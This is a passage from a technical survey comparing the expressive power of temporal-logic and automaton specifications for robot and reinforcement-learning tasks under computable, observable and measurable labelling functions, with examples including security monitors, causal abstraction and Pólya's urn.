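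Labels that use a fixed number of counters cannot encode every requirement either. Suppose a robot types round and square brackets, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After n opening brackets there are 2ⁿ possible histories. For any two of them, some sequence of closing brackets is right for one and wrong for the other, so the labels and the automaton must together distinguish all 2ⁿ. But if the labels use c counters that change by at most one per step, each counter has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n steps. Together with k states of finite memory, that makes at most k(2n + 1)ᶜ combinations. For any fixed k and c, this is less than 2ⁿ when n is large enough. A label that reads a stack can be true exactly when the latest closing bracket matches.

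### Labels that depend only on the time

A clock label depends only on the number of the current step. It can be true on any set of step numbers, such as the even numbers, the primes, or a set that no program can compute. However complex the set is, the label carries no information about what the robot has done.

As before, the label for even steps makes Wolper's requirement expressible. Clock labels also let LTLf express "the trace has even length", because this means that the last step, counting from 0, is odd. With the label "prime step", LTLf can express the non-regular requirement that the robot is at the coffee machine at every prime step.

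Neither a clock nor finite memory helps at the library desk. The clock shows the same time after two histories of equal length, even if their balances differ, and continues to do so. Once the length is at least k, a finite automaton with k states must be in the same state after some two such histories with different balances, and from then on it treats them alike. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so LTLf fails as well.

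Even with clock labels, LTLf cannot express "an even number of deliveries". The proof uses a fact about Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and a circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Ajtai (*Σ¹₁-Formulae on Finite Structures*, 1983) and Furst, Saxe and Sipser (*Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, 1984) independently proved that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute parity, that is, whether the number of 1s among n input bits is even. In 1986 Håstad strengthened this result by proving that circuits of depth d need a number of gates that grows exponentially in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute parity.

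The robot's moves in the corridor can encode any sequence of bits. The robot first enters the office. For each bit 1, it then moves left and back right, which adds one delivery, and for each bit 0, it moves right into the wall twice. The parity of the deliveries therefore determines the parity of the bits. At each step, a label that depends only on the time, the current move or both is a constant, one of the bits or the negation of a bit.

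Suppose that an LTLf formula with such labels expressed the requirement. For each number of bits, fix the episode length T and build a circuit with one output for every part φ of the formula and every step t, which is 1 if φ holds at t:

- For a label, the output is the constant, bit or negated bit just described.
- "Not" and "and" need one gate each at every step.
- "Next φ" at step t reuses the output for φ at step t + 1. At the last step it is 0.
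- "φ until ψ" at step t is an "or" over all steps k from t onwards. Each of its inputs is an "and" of the output for ψ at k and the outputs for φ from t to k − 1.

Each operator adds at most two gates to the longest chain and at most about T² gates to the circuit. The depth therefore depends only on the formula, and the size grows polynomially with the episode's length. The output for the whole formula at step 0 would give the parity of the bits, which contradicts the theorem. So even with every clock label available, LTLf cannot express "an even number of deliveries", while a two-state automaton can. Clock labels therefore don't remove the separation between the languages, although Wolper's requirement no longer demonstrates it.

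LTLf with arbitrary clock labels expresses the same regular requirements as LTLf with periodic clocks. This follows from the construction above and a theorem that Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien proved in *Regular Languages in NC¹* (1992). The theorem states that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise a regular language only if first-order logic can define it with the help of statements such as "the step number is divisible by m".

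The circuit argument applies to clocks and to any other label that a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute from the history. One such label is "the robot's moves so far read the same backwards as forwards", since a circuit can compare all the opposite pairs of moves at once. This label needs a lot of memory, because for any two different histories of length n, some continuation makes one a palindrome but not the other. A machine that produces the label one step at a time therefore needs a different memory state for each of up to 2ⁿ histories. Yet LTLf with this label still cannot express "an even number of deliveries", which it can easily express with a one-bit label that toggles at each delivery. Whether a label removes this separation depends on what it can compute, and the amount of memory it needs is a poor guide.

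### Learning the labelling and the machine together

Memory can move between the labels and the machine, which raises the question of whether an agent's behaviour reveals how it is divided between them. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study almost exactly this problem in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their algorithm has to find both a labelling and a reward machine for an agent that already performs its task well, using only the agent's policy as a function of the history of environment states. It has no access to the rewards, the labels or the machine's states.

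The main evidence comes from pairs of histories after which the agent chooses its actions differently in the same cell. The machine must be in different states after the two histories in each pair. Shehab and colleagues collect these pairs, encode the unknown labelling and transitions as true-or-false variables, and use a solver to find all the combinations that meet this requirement for every pair.

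They prove that if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, any solution that fits all histories up to length |S|u² also fits all longer ones. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the environment state and the two machine states have at most |S|u² combinations, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the two occurrences shortens the history, but the environment and both machines still end in the same states. Any conflict between the candidate and the agent's behaviour therefore already appears in a history within the bound.

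In the experiments, the remaining solutions differed only in names, although the theorem does not guarantee that only one solution remains. In one task, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. With at most four machine states, the bound on history length is 256, but histories of length nine were enough. The solver found 36 solutions, which combine six ways of naming the machine's states with six ways of naming the labels. It found 12 solutions in a warehouse task, where the robot alternates between a pickup and a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. In both tasks, the algorithm grouped the cells correctly. Shehab and colleagues leave the further step of learning the reward values to existing methods.

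Some of the ambiguity goes deeper than names, because the pairs of histories constrain only how each cell changes the machine's state. For "coffee, then office" in the corridor, these changes are:

| Cell | from u0 | from u1 | from u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to u1 | stays | stays |
| 1 | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | stays | to u2 | stays |

The three labels "coffee", "office" and "neither" produce this table. So do four labels, one for each cell, if the machine treats the labels of cells 1 and 2 alike. The labelling groups the cells in the first case and the machine does in the second, but no behaviour can distinguish the two cases. Shehab and colleagues note that one can always allow as many labels as there are environment states, so the labelling never has to group anything. Cells whose rows differ must have different labels, so the data fix the coarsest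 possible grouping, but choosing it over a finer one is a convention.

Placing all the memory in the machine is also a convention. Shehab and colleagues define a label as a function of the current state, and Parac and colleagues define it as a function of one state, action and next state, so neither definition allows memory in the labels. If labels could have finite memory, a one-state machine that reads pairs such as (u1, {office}) would give the same rewards. The agent would still need the memory to choose its actions, and the histories reveal this need. But if a machine tracked the parity of deliveries and the agent never acted on it, the histories would contain no evidence of that memory.

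The solver has an optional constraint that reading the same label twice in a row must have the same effect as reading it once, which suits tasks where durations don't matter. This assumption about labels limits what a machine may count. The machine can't count the steps spent in the office modulo two, but it can still count arrivals, because the robot has to leave the office between arrivals and the label changes when it does.

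*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* presents a method that uses neural networks to learn both the labelling and the machine from rewards. The designer sets the number of labels and machine states in advance. The experiments used the correct number of labels, five. Agents did almost equally well with 5 machine states and with 30, so good performance is weak evidence of how many states the task requires.

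Even when the machine is known, the labels may be ambiguous. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) learns the labelling for a given machine and includes an algorithm that finds "unremovable reasoning shortcuts", which are wrong labellings that no amount of data can rule out. For instance, if the task is to visit the coffee machine and the mail room in either order, swapping the two labels never changes the reward.

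## Computable labels, and what a label costs to run and to write down

A label determined by the past may depend on the history in ways that no program can work out. Since designers write labels as code, it is natural to also require that labels be computable, meaning that some program can take any finite history and determine in finite time whether the label is true or false. For example, the clock label for prime steps is computable, but a clock label for an undecidable set of step numbers is not.

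Requiring labels to be computable excludes nearly all labels determined by the past, because there are only countably many programs. LTL and automata can then express only countably many requirements, even if the designer chooses the labels last.

### What a program can eventually detect

For arbitrary labels of the past, the question was whether a finite history confirms or refutes a requirement. For computable labels, it is whether a program can find this out while it reads the run step by step:

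- F p can express a requirement if some program eventually reports success on every run that meets it, and never on any other run.
- G p can express a requirement if some program eventually reports a violation on every run that violates it, and never on any other run.
- GF p can express a requirement if some program sends infinitely many signals on every run that meets it, and only finitely many on every other run.

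FG p is again the counterpart of GF p, with infinitely many signals on the runs that violate the requirement.

A label can have a computable value at every step even though the program may need a long time to recognise a success. Suppose that a program lists histories that guarantee success. Let p hold at step t if the program lists some initial part of the current run within its first t operations. This can be checked in finite time, even though it may be undecidable whether a given history will ever be listed. If the program ever lists an initial part of the run, p eventually becomes true.

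### A run that begins with the code of a program

Suppose an operator types a natural number n, which is the first state of the run, and the robot then moves about forever. In a standard numbering, every natural number codes a program. The requirement is "the first number in the run codes a program that halts".

F p expresses this requirement if p holds at step t whenever program n halts within t operations. Simulating program n for t operations is enough to compute p at step t.

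No computable label makes G p express the same requirement. Suppose a computable label p did. To find out whether program n halts, take the run in which the operator types n and the robot always goes right. Then alternate between simulating program n and computing p at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on of this run. If program n halts, the simulation eventually shows it. If it never halts, the run violates the requirement, so p is false at some step. The search would therefore always end with the right answer and solve the halting problem, which Turing proved in 1936 to be impossible for any program.

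If p may be any label of the past, it can mean "program n halts" at every step, and both formulas express the requirement.

| Requirement on the first number | F p, computable p | G p, computable p | F p or G p, any label of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| its program halts | yes | no | yes |
| its program never halts | no | yes | yes |

This example needs infinitely many possible first states. With finitely many states and actions, a requirement that is both open and closed depends only on a prefix of some fixed length, so a finite table can compute it. For a slightly different example in the corridor, let n be the number of times the robot goes left before it first goes right, and let a run be acceptable if program n halts or the robot never goes right. Every violation shows up in a finite history, so G p expresses this requirement for some label of the past, but by the argument above that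 label is not computable. GF p expresses the requirement with a computable label, which holds at every step before the first move right, and afterwards at step t if program n halts within t operations.

Requiring labels to be computable therefore restores a difference in expressiveness between formula shapes, but LTL and omega-regular automata still express the same requirements. The earlier proof that they are equally expressive translates an automaton into LTL with labels that mean "the automaton is now in state q". A program that can compute the labels the automaton reads can also run the automaton and compute these new labels, so the proof still holds.

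### Monitors that enforce security policies

Computer security researchers have studied G p with computable labels under a different name. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Such a mechanism has access only to the history, so it can enforce only safety properties. Schneider specifies policies with automata whose transitions have computable conditions on the current step. One example uses two states to forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automata may have infinitely many states, which are needed for a policy that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. However, Schneider expects the policies of real systems to need only a modest amount of memory.

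Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), add a condition, credited to Viswanathan, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite execution is acceptable so far. They prove that exactly the co-recursively enumerable policies satisfy all the conditions. For such a policy, some procedure rejects every violating program in finite time and runs forever on every other program.

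Their model is close to the halting example, because the first event of every execution encodes the program that produces it. The proof postpones verdicts in the same way. Given a procedure that rejects violating programs, the monitor rejects an execution of length t if the procedure rejects the encoded program within t operations. "The program never halts" is therefore one of these policies, as the table suggests.

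GF p also has a counterpart in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), which studies monitors that can hold back a program's actions and release them later. These monitors can enforce what the paper calls infinite renewal properties, for which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. The empty run must be valid, and an algorithm must decide which finite runs are valid. An infinite renewal property is GF p, where p means "the run so far is valid".

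The designer of a monitor has less freedom than the designer of a label, because the program may stop at any time and whatever the monitor has released by then must be valid on its own. Suppose the requirement is that a program eventually closes every resource it opens. The run "open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, …" is valid, but some resource is always open after the first action, so no prefix except the empty one is valid. Ligatti and colleagues therefore class this requirement as a non-renewal property. GF p can still express it with another computable label, where p holds at the start and afterwards whenever the program has closed every resource that was open when p last held.

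### Time limits and deadlines

A computable label may take a very long time to compute. We could limit it to a fixed number of operations at each step of the run, but on infinite runs this limit does not reduce what LTL or automata can express.

For any computable label p in an environment with finitely many states and actions, we can build a second label, p′, that does only a few operations per step. It records the run and computes the values of p in order, starting from step 0. Whenever it finishes a value, it outputs that value, and at all other steps it outputs "false". Each value takes a finite time to compute, so p′ eventually outputs every value of p. F p′ is therefore equivalent to F p, and GF p′ to GF p. The same construction works for G and FG if p′ outputs "true" instead of "false" while it is still computing a value.

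For example, suppose the requirement is that the robot goes left a prime number of times before it first goes right. If it goes left 7 times, the label can try the divisors 2 to 6, one per step, and report success after the last one. F p is true regardless of the delay.

The delays vary, so a formula that compares two labels at the same step may no longer work with the slower versions. But GF, "and", "or" and "not" can express every requirement that LTL or automata can express with computable labels, and delays don't affect these operators. The slower labels need more memory because they have to store a growing backlog of steps.

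Running time matters when there is a deadline. In the halting example, p cannot meet any computable deadline. Suppose p had to become true within d(n) steps whenever program n halts, where d is a computable function. We could then compute p for the first d(n) steps and so decide whether program n halts, which is again impossible.

When every episode ends, labels must finish their computation by the last step. Suppose an operator types a chess position on an n-by-n board, the episode ends at once, and it is acceptable if White can force a win. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this. If labels must run in polynomial time, none of LTLf, finite automata or reward machines can express the requirement, because evaluating a fixed formula or machine adds only polynomial time. If the run continues forever after the operator types the position, F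 p can express the requirement, because the labels then have no last step to finish by. The time limit affects all three languages equally, since a label can still run a finite automaton in a fixed amount of time per step.

A deadline may also come from what happens outside the program. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished with the resource, and the policy is that it must not use the resource after that. A monitor could enforce this policy at either of two moments:

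- It could block the announcement if the program might still use the resource later. No algorithm can decide this for every program.
- It could object when the program actually uses the resource after the announcement. This is easy to check, but the service may already have lent the resource to someone else.

The same programs violate both rules, so a definition based only on which programs violate the policy cannot distinguish them. Hamlen and colleagues therefore add a second condition for policies that monitors can enforce. Some algorithm must be able to rewrite every program into one that obeys the policy, without changing the behaviour of programs that already obey it.

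Adding a deadline can also change the kind of requirement. "No user waits forever" is not a safety property, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a maximum measured in execution steps but not one measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped.

### The length of a specification

One could also charge for the length of a specification, counting both the formula or machine and the programs that compute its labels. But if the designer can write labels in a universal programming language, one that can express every computable function, all the specification languages need almost the same total length. For finite episodes, the argument has three steps:

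1. Take the shortest specification of a requirement in language A. It consists of a formula φ and a program for the labels.
2. Write a single program that contains φ, the label program and an interpreter for A. It makes the label "acc" true at each step where φ would accept the episode if it ended there.
3. In language B, use a fixed formula that means "acc holds at the last step".

The specification in B is at most a constant longer than the one in A. The constant covers the interpreter and the fixed formula, and it depends on the two languages but not on the requirement. The same argument works with A and B exchanged. Kolmogorov used this reasoning in 1965 to show that the choice of universal programming language changes the length of an object's shortest description by at most a constant. For endless runs, the formula in B must also state when an infinite run is acceptable, so the constant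 also depends on how many GF conditions this takes.

An interpreter may take thousands of characters, so the argument does not rule out real differences for short specifications. It does show that no language's advantage can keep growing with the complexity of the requirement.

Such an advantage can exist when the labels are weak. Suppose an episode in the corridor is acceptable if the robot's twentieth action from the end was "left". With a label for the action just taken, LTLf expresses this as "eventually (left and next … next last)", with 19 occurrences of "next". A reward machine with memoryless labels needs at least 2¹⁸ (262,144) states. The last 20 actions can form 2²⁰ different sequences, and for any two of them, some continuation makes one episode acceptable and the other not. The machine's state and the robot's cell must together distinguish all these sequences, and since there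 are only four cells, the machine needs at least a quarter as many states as there are sequences.

If we replace 20 with k, the formula grows linearly in k and the machine grows exponentially. But if a label can be any program, a short program can store the last k actions, and both languages need only a few symbols to read its result. A length penalty can therefore systematically distinguish the languages only if the language for writing labels is weak.

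### Guards in linear arithmetic

The symbolic reward machines that Krug and Neider introduced in 2026 have a suitably weak label language. Each guard, the condition for taking a transition, is a formula of linear real arithmetic, which combines linear inequalities such as "x ≥ 5" or "x + 2y < 7" with "and", "or" and "not". The formula's variables are the components of the environment's current state, such as a car's position and speed. The reward depends on the machine's state and the guard.

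Krug and Neider require that exactly one transition be possible for each machine state and input. To check this, an algorithm must be able to tell whether two guards can be true together, so Krug and Neider allow only logics in which satisfiability and validity are decidable.

The guards are weak because of linear arithmetic and the choice of state. Decidability alone would not make them weak. If the state were the complete history of a run, guards in monadic second-order logic over finite words would also be decidable, and a single guard could express any regular requirement. But a formula of linear arithmetic with one variable can pick out only finitely many intervals and isolated points. If the guards read the number n from the halting example, all sufficiently large values of n therefore satisfy the same guards. Since there are arbitrarily large codes both for programs that halt and for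 programs that don't, no symbolic reward machine can express the requirement, however many states it has.

The experiments use an office with 15 by 11 positions, a continuous version of that office, and a car in a valley between two hills. In one office task, the robot must visit two inner offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The car must climb the right hill, return to the middle and almost stop, then climb the left hill.

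When the agent knew the machine, symbolic and ordinary reward machines gave identical results with the same random seeds. Krug and Neider had predicted this, since naming each guard and treating the names as labels turns a symbolic machine into an ordinary one. Agents with either kind learned optimal behaviour on the grid and good but not optimal behaviour in the continuous office. Standard learning methods did worse, even one that could see the last 100 states.

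Another algorithm learns the machine as well. It starts with a single state and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. After each mismatch, it uses a solver to find a machine with the fewest states that fits all the mismatched runs so far. The user supplies either the guards or only a template for them. In the experiments, the template was a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so a box in the office takes four numbers. Minimising the number of states makes sense because the guards can't replace the machine's memory.

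With guards from the user, the algorithm found a machine for the inner-office task that had one state fewer than the intended machine and gave the same rewards on every run that could occur. With templates in the continuous office, some bounds were wrong by up to about 0.002, so the machine gave wrong rewards in narrow strips near the edge of a target area, though the agent still performed well. Counting states and guards leaves out the length of the numbers. The solver set one bound to about 4.99995 instead of 5, and a penalty for digits would have favoured 5.

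### Unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms

Research on neural networks has run into a closely related problem. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. It uses an alignment map, which translates the network's internal activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the coordinates for a variable with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer, this test is trivial. Every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

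- There are only countably many possible inputs.
- The activations in every layer determine the input.
- In every layer, suitable activations can produce any of the possible outputs.
- The network has enough neurons to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers replacement values that can come from running the network on other inputs, possibly with earlier replacements. The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since the activations determine the input, the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them and keep the remaining information in the spare neurons. It can then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Like the label "the requirement is met", the map itself performs the computation that the test was supposed to find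 elsewhere.

In experiments, the effect also appeared in networks that could not do the task. The language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. A flexible map reached perfect accuracy on models with random weights. On the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps' accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

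These experiments cover a case outside the theorem, since untrained networks violate its last condition. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, and the learned maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

The dilemma in the title is how to restrict the maps. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Without this assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Choosing linear arithmetic for guards is open to the same objection, since a task with a circular target area would look complicated only because circles aren't linear.

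The test with new names suggests a way to restrict labels without a measure of complexity, which is to judge a labelling by requirements its designer had not seen. A label that encodes one requirement would usually fail this test, while "coffee" and "office" would still be useful for many other tasks in the same building.

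## Observable labels and measurable labels

A robot can compute labels only from what its sensors record. People sometimes express this by requiring labels to be "measurable", but the word has two meanings. Engineers call a label measurable if they can check with instruments whether it holds, while mathematicians call it measurable if the set of trajectories on which it holds has a probability. These conditions have different consequences, so from here on "observable" means the first and "measurable" means the second.

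### A hazard that the robot cannot detect

Suppose that the floor in cell 2 of the corridor is slippery in some episodes and dry in others. The robot observes its cell but not the condition of the floor. The requirement is that it never stands on a slippery floor. Consider two trajectories:

- the dry run: 1, right, 2, right, 3, with a dry floor in cell 2
- the slippery run: the same cells and actions, with a slippery floor in cell 2

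A label is observable if its value at each step depends only on the observations and actions up to that step. The two runs have the same observations and actions, so every observable label has the same values on both, and the runs have the same trace. Any formula or machine therefore accepts both or rejects both. Since only the dry run meets the requirement, no language can express it with observable labels. HyperLTL can't express it either, because if the floor is always dry in one building and always slippery in another, the same policy produces the same set of traces in both.

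For any requirement R, two sets of trajectories show how closely observable labels can express R. The inner set contains a trajectory if every possible trajectory with the same observations and actions is in R. The outer set contains it if at least one such trajectory is in R. Observable labels can express R only if the two sets are equal. In the example, the inner set contains the runs that avoid cell 2, and the outer set contains all runs.

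A requirement about a hidden fact can still be expressed if the system reveals the fact later. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system that idles for a while and then either has an error and enters a recovery mode, or enters a success mode and never has an error. An observer can detect the two modes but not the error. On the runs of this system, "eventually an error" is equivalent to "eventually recovery", which uses only an observable label.

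### "Known to be safe" and "probably safe"

Designers who cannot express a requirement exactly can choose a substitute. One is the label "known to be safe", which is true at a step if every possible trajectory that matches the observations and actions so far has avoided the slippery floor. Another is "probably safe", which is true if the probability of having avoided it, given the same information, is above some threshold. Suppose that the floor is slippery in one episode out of ten and the threshold is 0.8:

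| Requirement | Dry run | Slippery run |
|---|---|---|
| never on a slippery floor | met | violated |
| always known to be safe | violated | violated |
| always probably safe | met | met |

The first substitute rejects a safe run and the second accepts an unsafe one. Changing the threshold doesn't help, since the probability after the robot has entered cell 2 is 0.9 in both runs.

Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, build alarms of the second kind. In their example, a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor reads "icy" in the last two cases. The readings "dry, icy, icy" have a probability of 11/20. Of this, 9/40 comes from a path that ends on ice and 13/40 from paths that end off the road. The risk of being off the road after these readings is therefore 13/22, or about 59%. With a threshold of 25% and at most three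 readings, a correct alarm sounds exactly when the last two readings are "icy".

A small automaton can compute this alarm, but van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a given automaton is correct is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it in general. Their prototype still found alarms that are provably correct on 10²² sequences of readings. An alarm is correct here if it sounds when the risk is high; a car on ice may still set off a correct alarm.

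A substitute can also combine knowledge with probability. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) covers agents that must satisfy an LTL formula without observing the full state. Its method first identifies sets of states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, even if the agent knows only that the true state is somewhere in the set. The reward is then the largest probability that the agent's belief assigns to any such set.

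### Why observability does not separate the languages

Now suppose the observations settle the requirement, meaning that the inner and outer sets are equal. The earlier arguments then apply to observation histories instead of full histories. If labels may depend on the whole sequence of observations, including future ones, a single label can be true at step 0 exactly when the run is acceptable. If every episode ends and the observations show when it ends, the label q, which is true at the last step of an acceptable episode, is observable, and F q expresses the requirement.

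LTL and omega-regular automata remain equally expressive on endless runs. The proof for labels of the past used the label "the automaton is now in state q". If the automaton reads observable labels, this label is observable too, because the observations and actions so far determine everything the automaton has read.

Requiring labels to be observable limits what any language can express, but it limits LTL and automata equally. Some definitions also require a label to depend only on the current observation. Differences between the languages can then reappear, because labels can't record past observations. For instance, if "coffee" is the only label in the corridor, automata can express Wolper's requirement about even steps but LTL cannot, even though the robot observes its cell perfectly.

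### When a set of trajectories has a probability

The mathematical sense of "measurable" matters when runs are random. The environment and the policy together determine the probability of every finite history. In a Markov chain, the probability of the set of runs that begin with a given history is the probability of the first state multiplied by the probabilities of the transitions that follow (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020, *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*). The measurable sets are the smallest collection that contains all these sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. The probabilities of the histories determine a unique probability for each measurable set.

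A label is measurable if, for every step t, the set of runs on which it holds at t is measurable. Every LTL formula over measurable labels then has a probability. To prove this, let E(φ, t) be the set of runs on which φ holds at step t, and build up the formula:

- For a label, E(φ, t) is measurable by assumption.
- "Not" gives a complement, and "and" gives an intersection.
- "Next φ" at step t gives E(φ, t + 1).
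- "φ until ψ" at step t gives the union, over all k ≥ t, of the runs on which ψ holds at k and φ holds at every step from t to k − 1. This is a countable union of finite intersections.

The usual source for this fact is Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). The same steps don't work directly for hidden propositions, because "∃q" is a union over uncountably many ways to choose q. But every QPTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Muller automaton, and statements about which states the automaton visits infinitely often need only countably many operations.

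Without measurable labels, a formula may have no probability. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between left and right, so each run corresponds to an infinite sequence of heads and tails. Put two sequences in the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, and use the axiom of choice to choose one sequence from each group. Let V be the set of chosen sequences. For each finite set of places, reversing the tosses in those places turns V into another set. These countably many sets don't overlap, and together they contain every sequence.

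If V had a probability, all the other sets would have the same one, since reversing a fair coin toss changes no probabilities. Their probabilities would then add up to zero or infinity, but they have to add up to 1. So if the label p holds at step 0 exactly on the runs in V, the formula p has no probability. Subramani and colleagues rank policies by the expected truth value of an LTL formula, and that value does not exist for this formula under the coin-tossing policy.

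Non-anticipating labels avoid the problem if there are countably many states and actions. There are then only countably many histories up to step t, so the set of runs on which such a label holds at step t is a countable union of measurable sets and is therefore measurable. This is true even for labels that no program can compute. With real-valued positions, even a label that depends only on the current state can fail to be measurable.

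### A label of the past for every measurable requirement

If a label can depend on the future, requiring it to be measurable barely restricts it, because the label "the run is in R" is measurable whenever R is. More surprisingly, measurable labels that are non-anticipating, meaning they depend only on the past, can express every measurable requirement if we ignore errors that have probability zero, though they cannot express every one exactly.

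The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law. For fixed environment and policy probabilities, P(R | hₜ) is the probability that the run is in R, given its history up to step t. By the law, with probability 1, P(R | hₜ) converges to 1 if the run is in R and to 0 otherwise. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes the idea as "things need to get (nearly) decided, eventually".

Let p hold at step t if P(R | hₜ) is greater than ½. Apart from an exceptional set of probability zero, there are two cases:

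1. If the run is in R, P(R | hₜ) converges to 1. From some step on it stays above ½, so FG p is true.
2. If the run is not in R, P(R | hₜ) converges to 0. From some step on it stays below ½, so p is false from then on and FG p is false.

So FG p is equivalent to R except on a set of probability zero. The label depends only on the history, so it is measurable in any environment with countably many states and actions. GF p is also equivalent to R except on a set of probability zero, because the label eventually stops changing with probability 1.

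Some differences that hold for exact expressibility with labels of the past disappear when a formula only has to match a requirement with probability 1 under a given probability law. For example, no such label makes GF p exactly equivalent to "only finitely many visits to the coffee machine", but for any given law, some label makes the two agree with probability 1. Deterministic Büchi automata and LTL can therefore express every measurable requirement in this weaker sense. They can also express the requirements outside the Borel hierarchy that nondeterministic one-counter automata can express, because by a theorem of Luzin each of these differs from a measurable set only by a set of probability zero.

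### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. With probability 1, the fraction of red balls converges to a limit X, and X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let R be "red is the majority in the limit", that is, X > ½.

The draws behave like tosses of a coin whose unknown probability of landing red is X. After two red draws, the urn holds three red balls and one black. The probability of drawing two reds is x² if X = x, so the density of X is now proportional to x². Scaled to a total of 1, it is 3x², and the probability of X > ½ is

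∫ 3x² dx from ½ to 1 = 1 − (½)³ = 7/8.

The same calculation gives the probability for other histories:

| Draws so far | Red balls | Black balls | P(X > ½) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | false |
| red | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | true |
| red, red | 3 | 1 | 7/8 | true |
| red, red, black | 3 | 2 | 11/16 | true |
| red, red, black, black | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | false |
| red, red, black, black, black | 3 | 4 | 11/32 | false |

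By symmetry, the probability is above ½ exactly when the urn holds more red balls than black. So p means "red leads", and FG p expresses a statement about the limit as "from some point on, red leads".

The two statements can disagree on individual runs. If the draws are red, red, black, red, black and so on, red leads after every draw but the fraction of red balls converges to ½, so FG p is true and R is false. Apart from runs where the fraction has no limit, the statements can disagree only on runs where it converges to exactly ½, and these have probability zero.

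The simpler formulas F p and G p cannot express R for any label p of the past, even if we ignore a set of outcomes with probability zero. Whatever the urn contains, "red wins in the limit" and "red does not win" both still have positive probability. Suppose that F p matched R with probability 1. Since R has positive probability, p would have to hold after some possible history. F p would then be true on every continuation of that history, including the continuations on which red does not win, which together have positive probability. The argument against G p is similar, starting from a history after which p is false.

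In a finite Markov chain, F p is enough for omega-regular requirements. If an automaton for the requirement runs alongside the chain, the combined process eventually enters a group of states, never leaves it, and visits every state in it infinitely often. From then on the probability of success is 0 or 1, so p can mean that the process has entered a group in which it succeeds. The urn is different because it has infinitely many possible contents.

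### Why one label does not work for every policy

To construct p, the designer must know the probability distribution over runs. In the corridor, suppose the robot has moved from cell 1 to cell 2 and R is "only finitely many visits to the coffee machine". The conditional probability of R is 1 if the robot always goes right and 0 if it tosses a fair coin at every step. So p must be true under the first policy and false under the second, even though the history is the same. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009), in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, prove a version of Lévy's law without a probability distribution, but it still needs a rule for which bets on the next step are available.

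No choice of label avoids this in general. Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so if policies may use the past, some deterministic policy produces each trajectory with probability 1. A formula that is right with probability 1 under every policy must therefore be right on every trajectory, and the limits on exact expressibility apply again. For instance, no LTL formula over finitely many labels of the past is right under every policy for the requirement "the lower limit of the fraction of moves that end at the coffee machine is at least ½". FG p does express this requirement with probability 1 under any one policy, if p is chosen for that policy.

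One label can be enough if the requirement is omega-regular and policies depend only on the current state, as in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues. A deterministic Muller automaton for the requirement runs alongside a finite environment, and the label p holds when the states the automaton visited in the second half of the run so far form an accepting set. Under any such policy, the combined process is a finite Markov chain, so it eventually stays in one group of states and keeps visiting all of them. The probability that the second half misses one of these states shrinks exponentially with its length, so with probability 1 this happens only finitely often. FG p, which says that p holds at every step from some point on, therefore gives the right answer with probability 1, and defining p doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities.

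Esparza and colleagues use a related idea to monitor a finite chain with unknown probabilities. Their monitor observes the chain's states and restarts the run whenever it seems to have settled into a set of states that would violate the requirement. If the requirement has positive probability, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts only finitely often and the last run meets the requirement. The method depends on detecting when the chain returns to an earlier state, which may be impossible if the monitor observes only labels.

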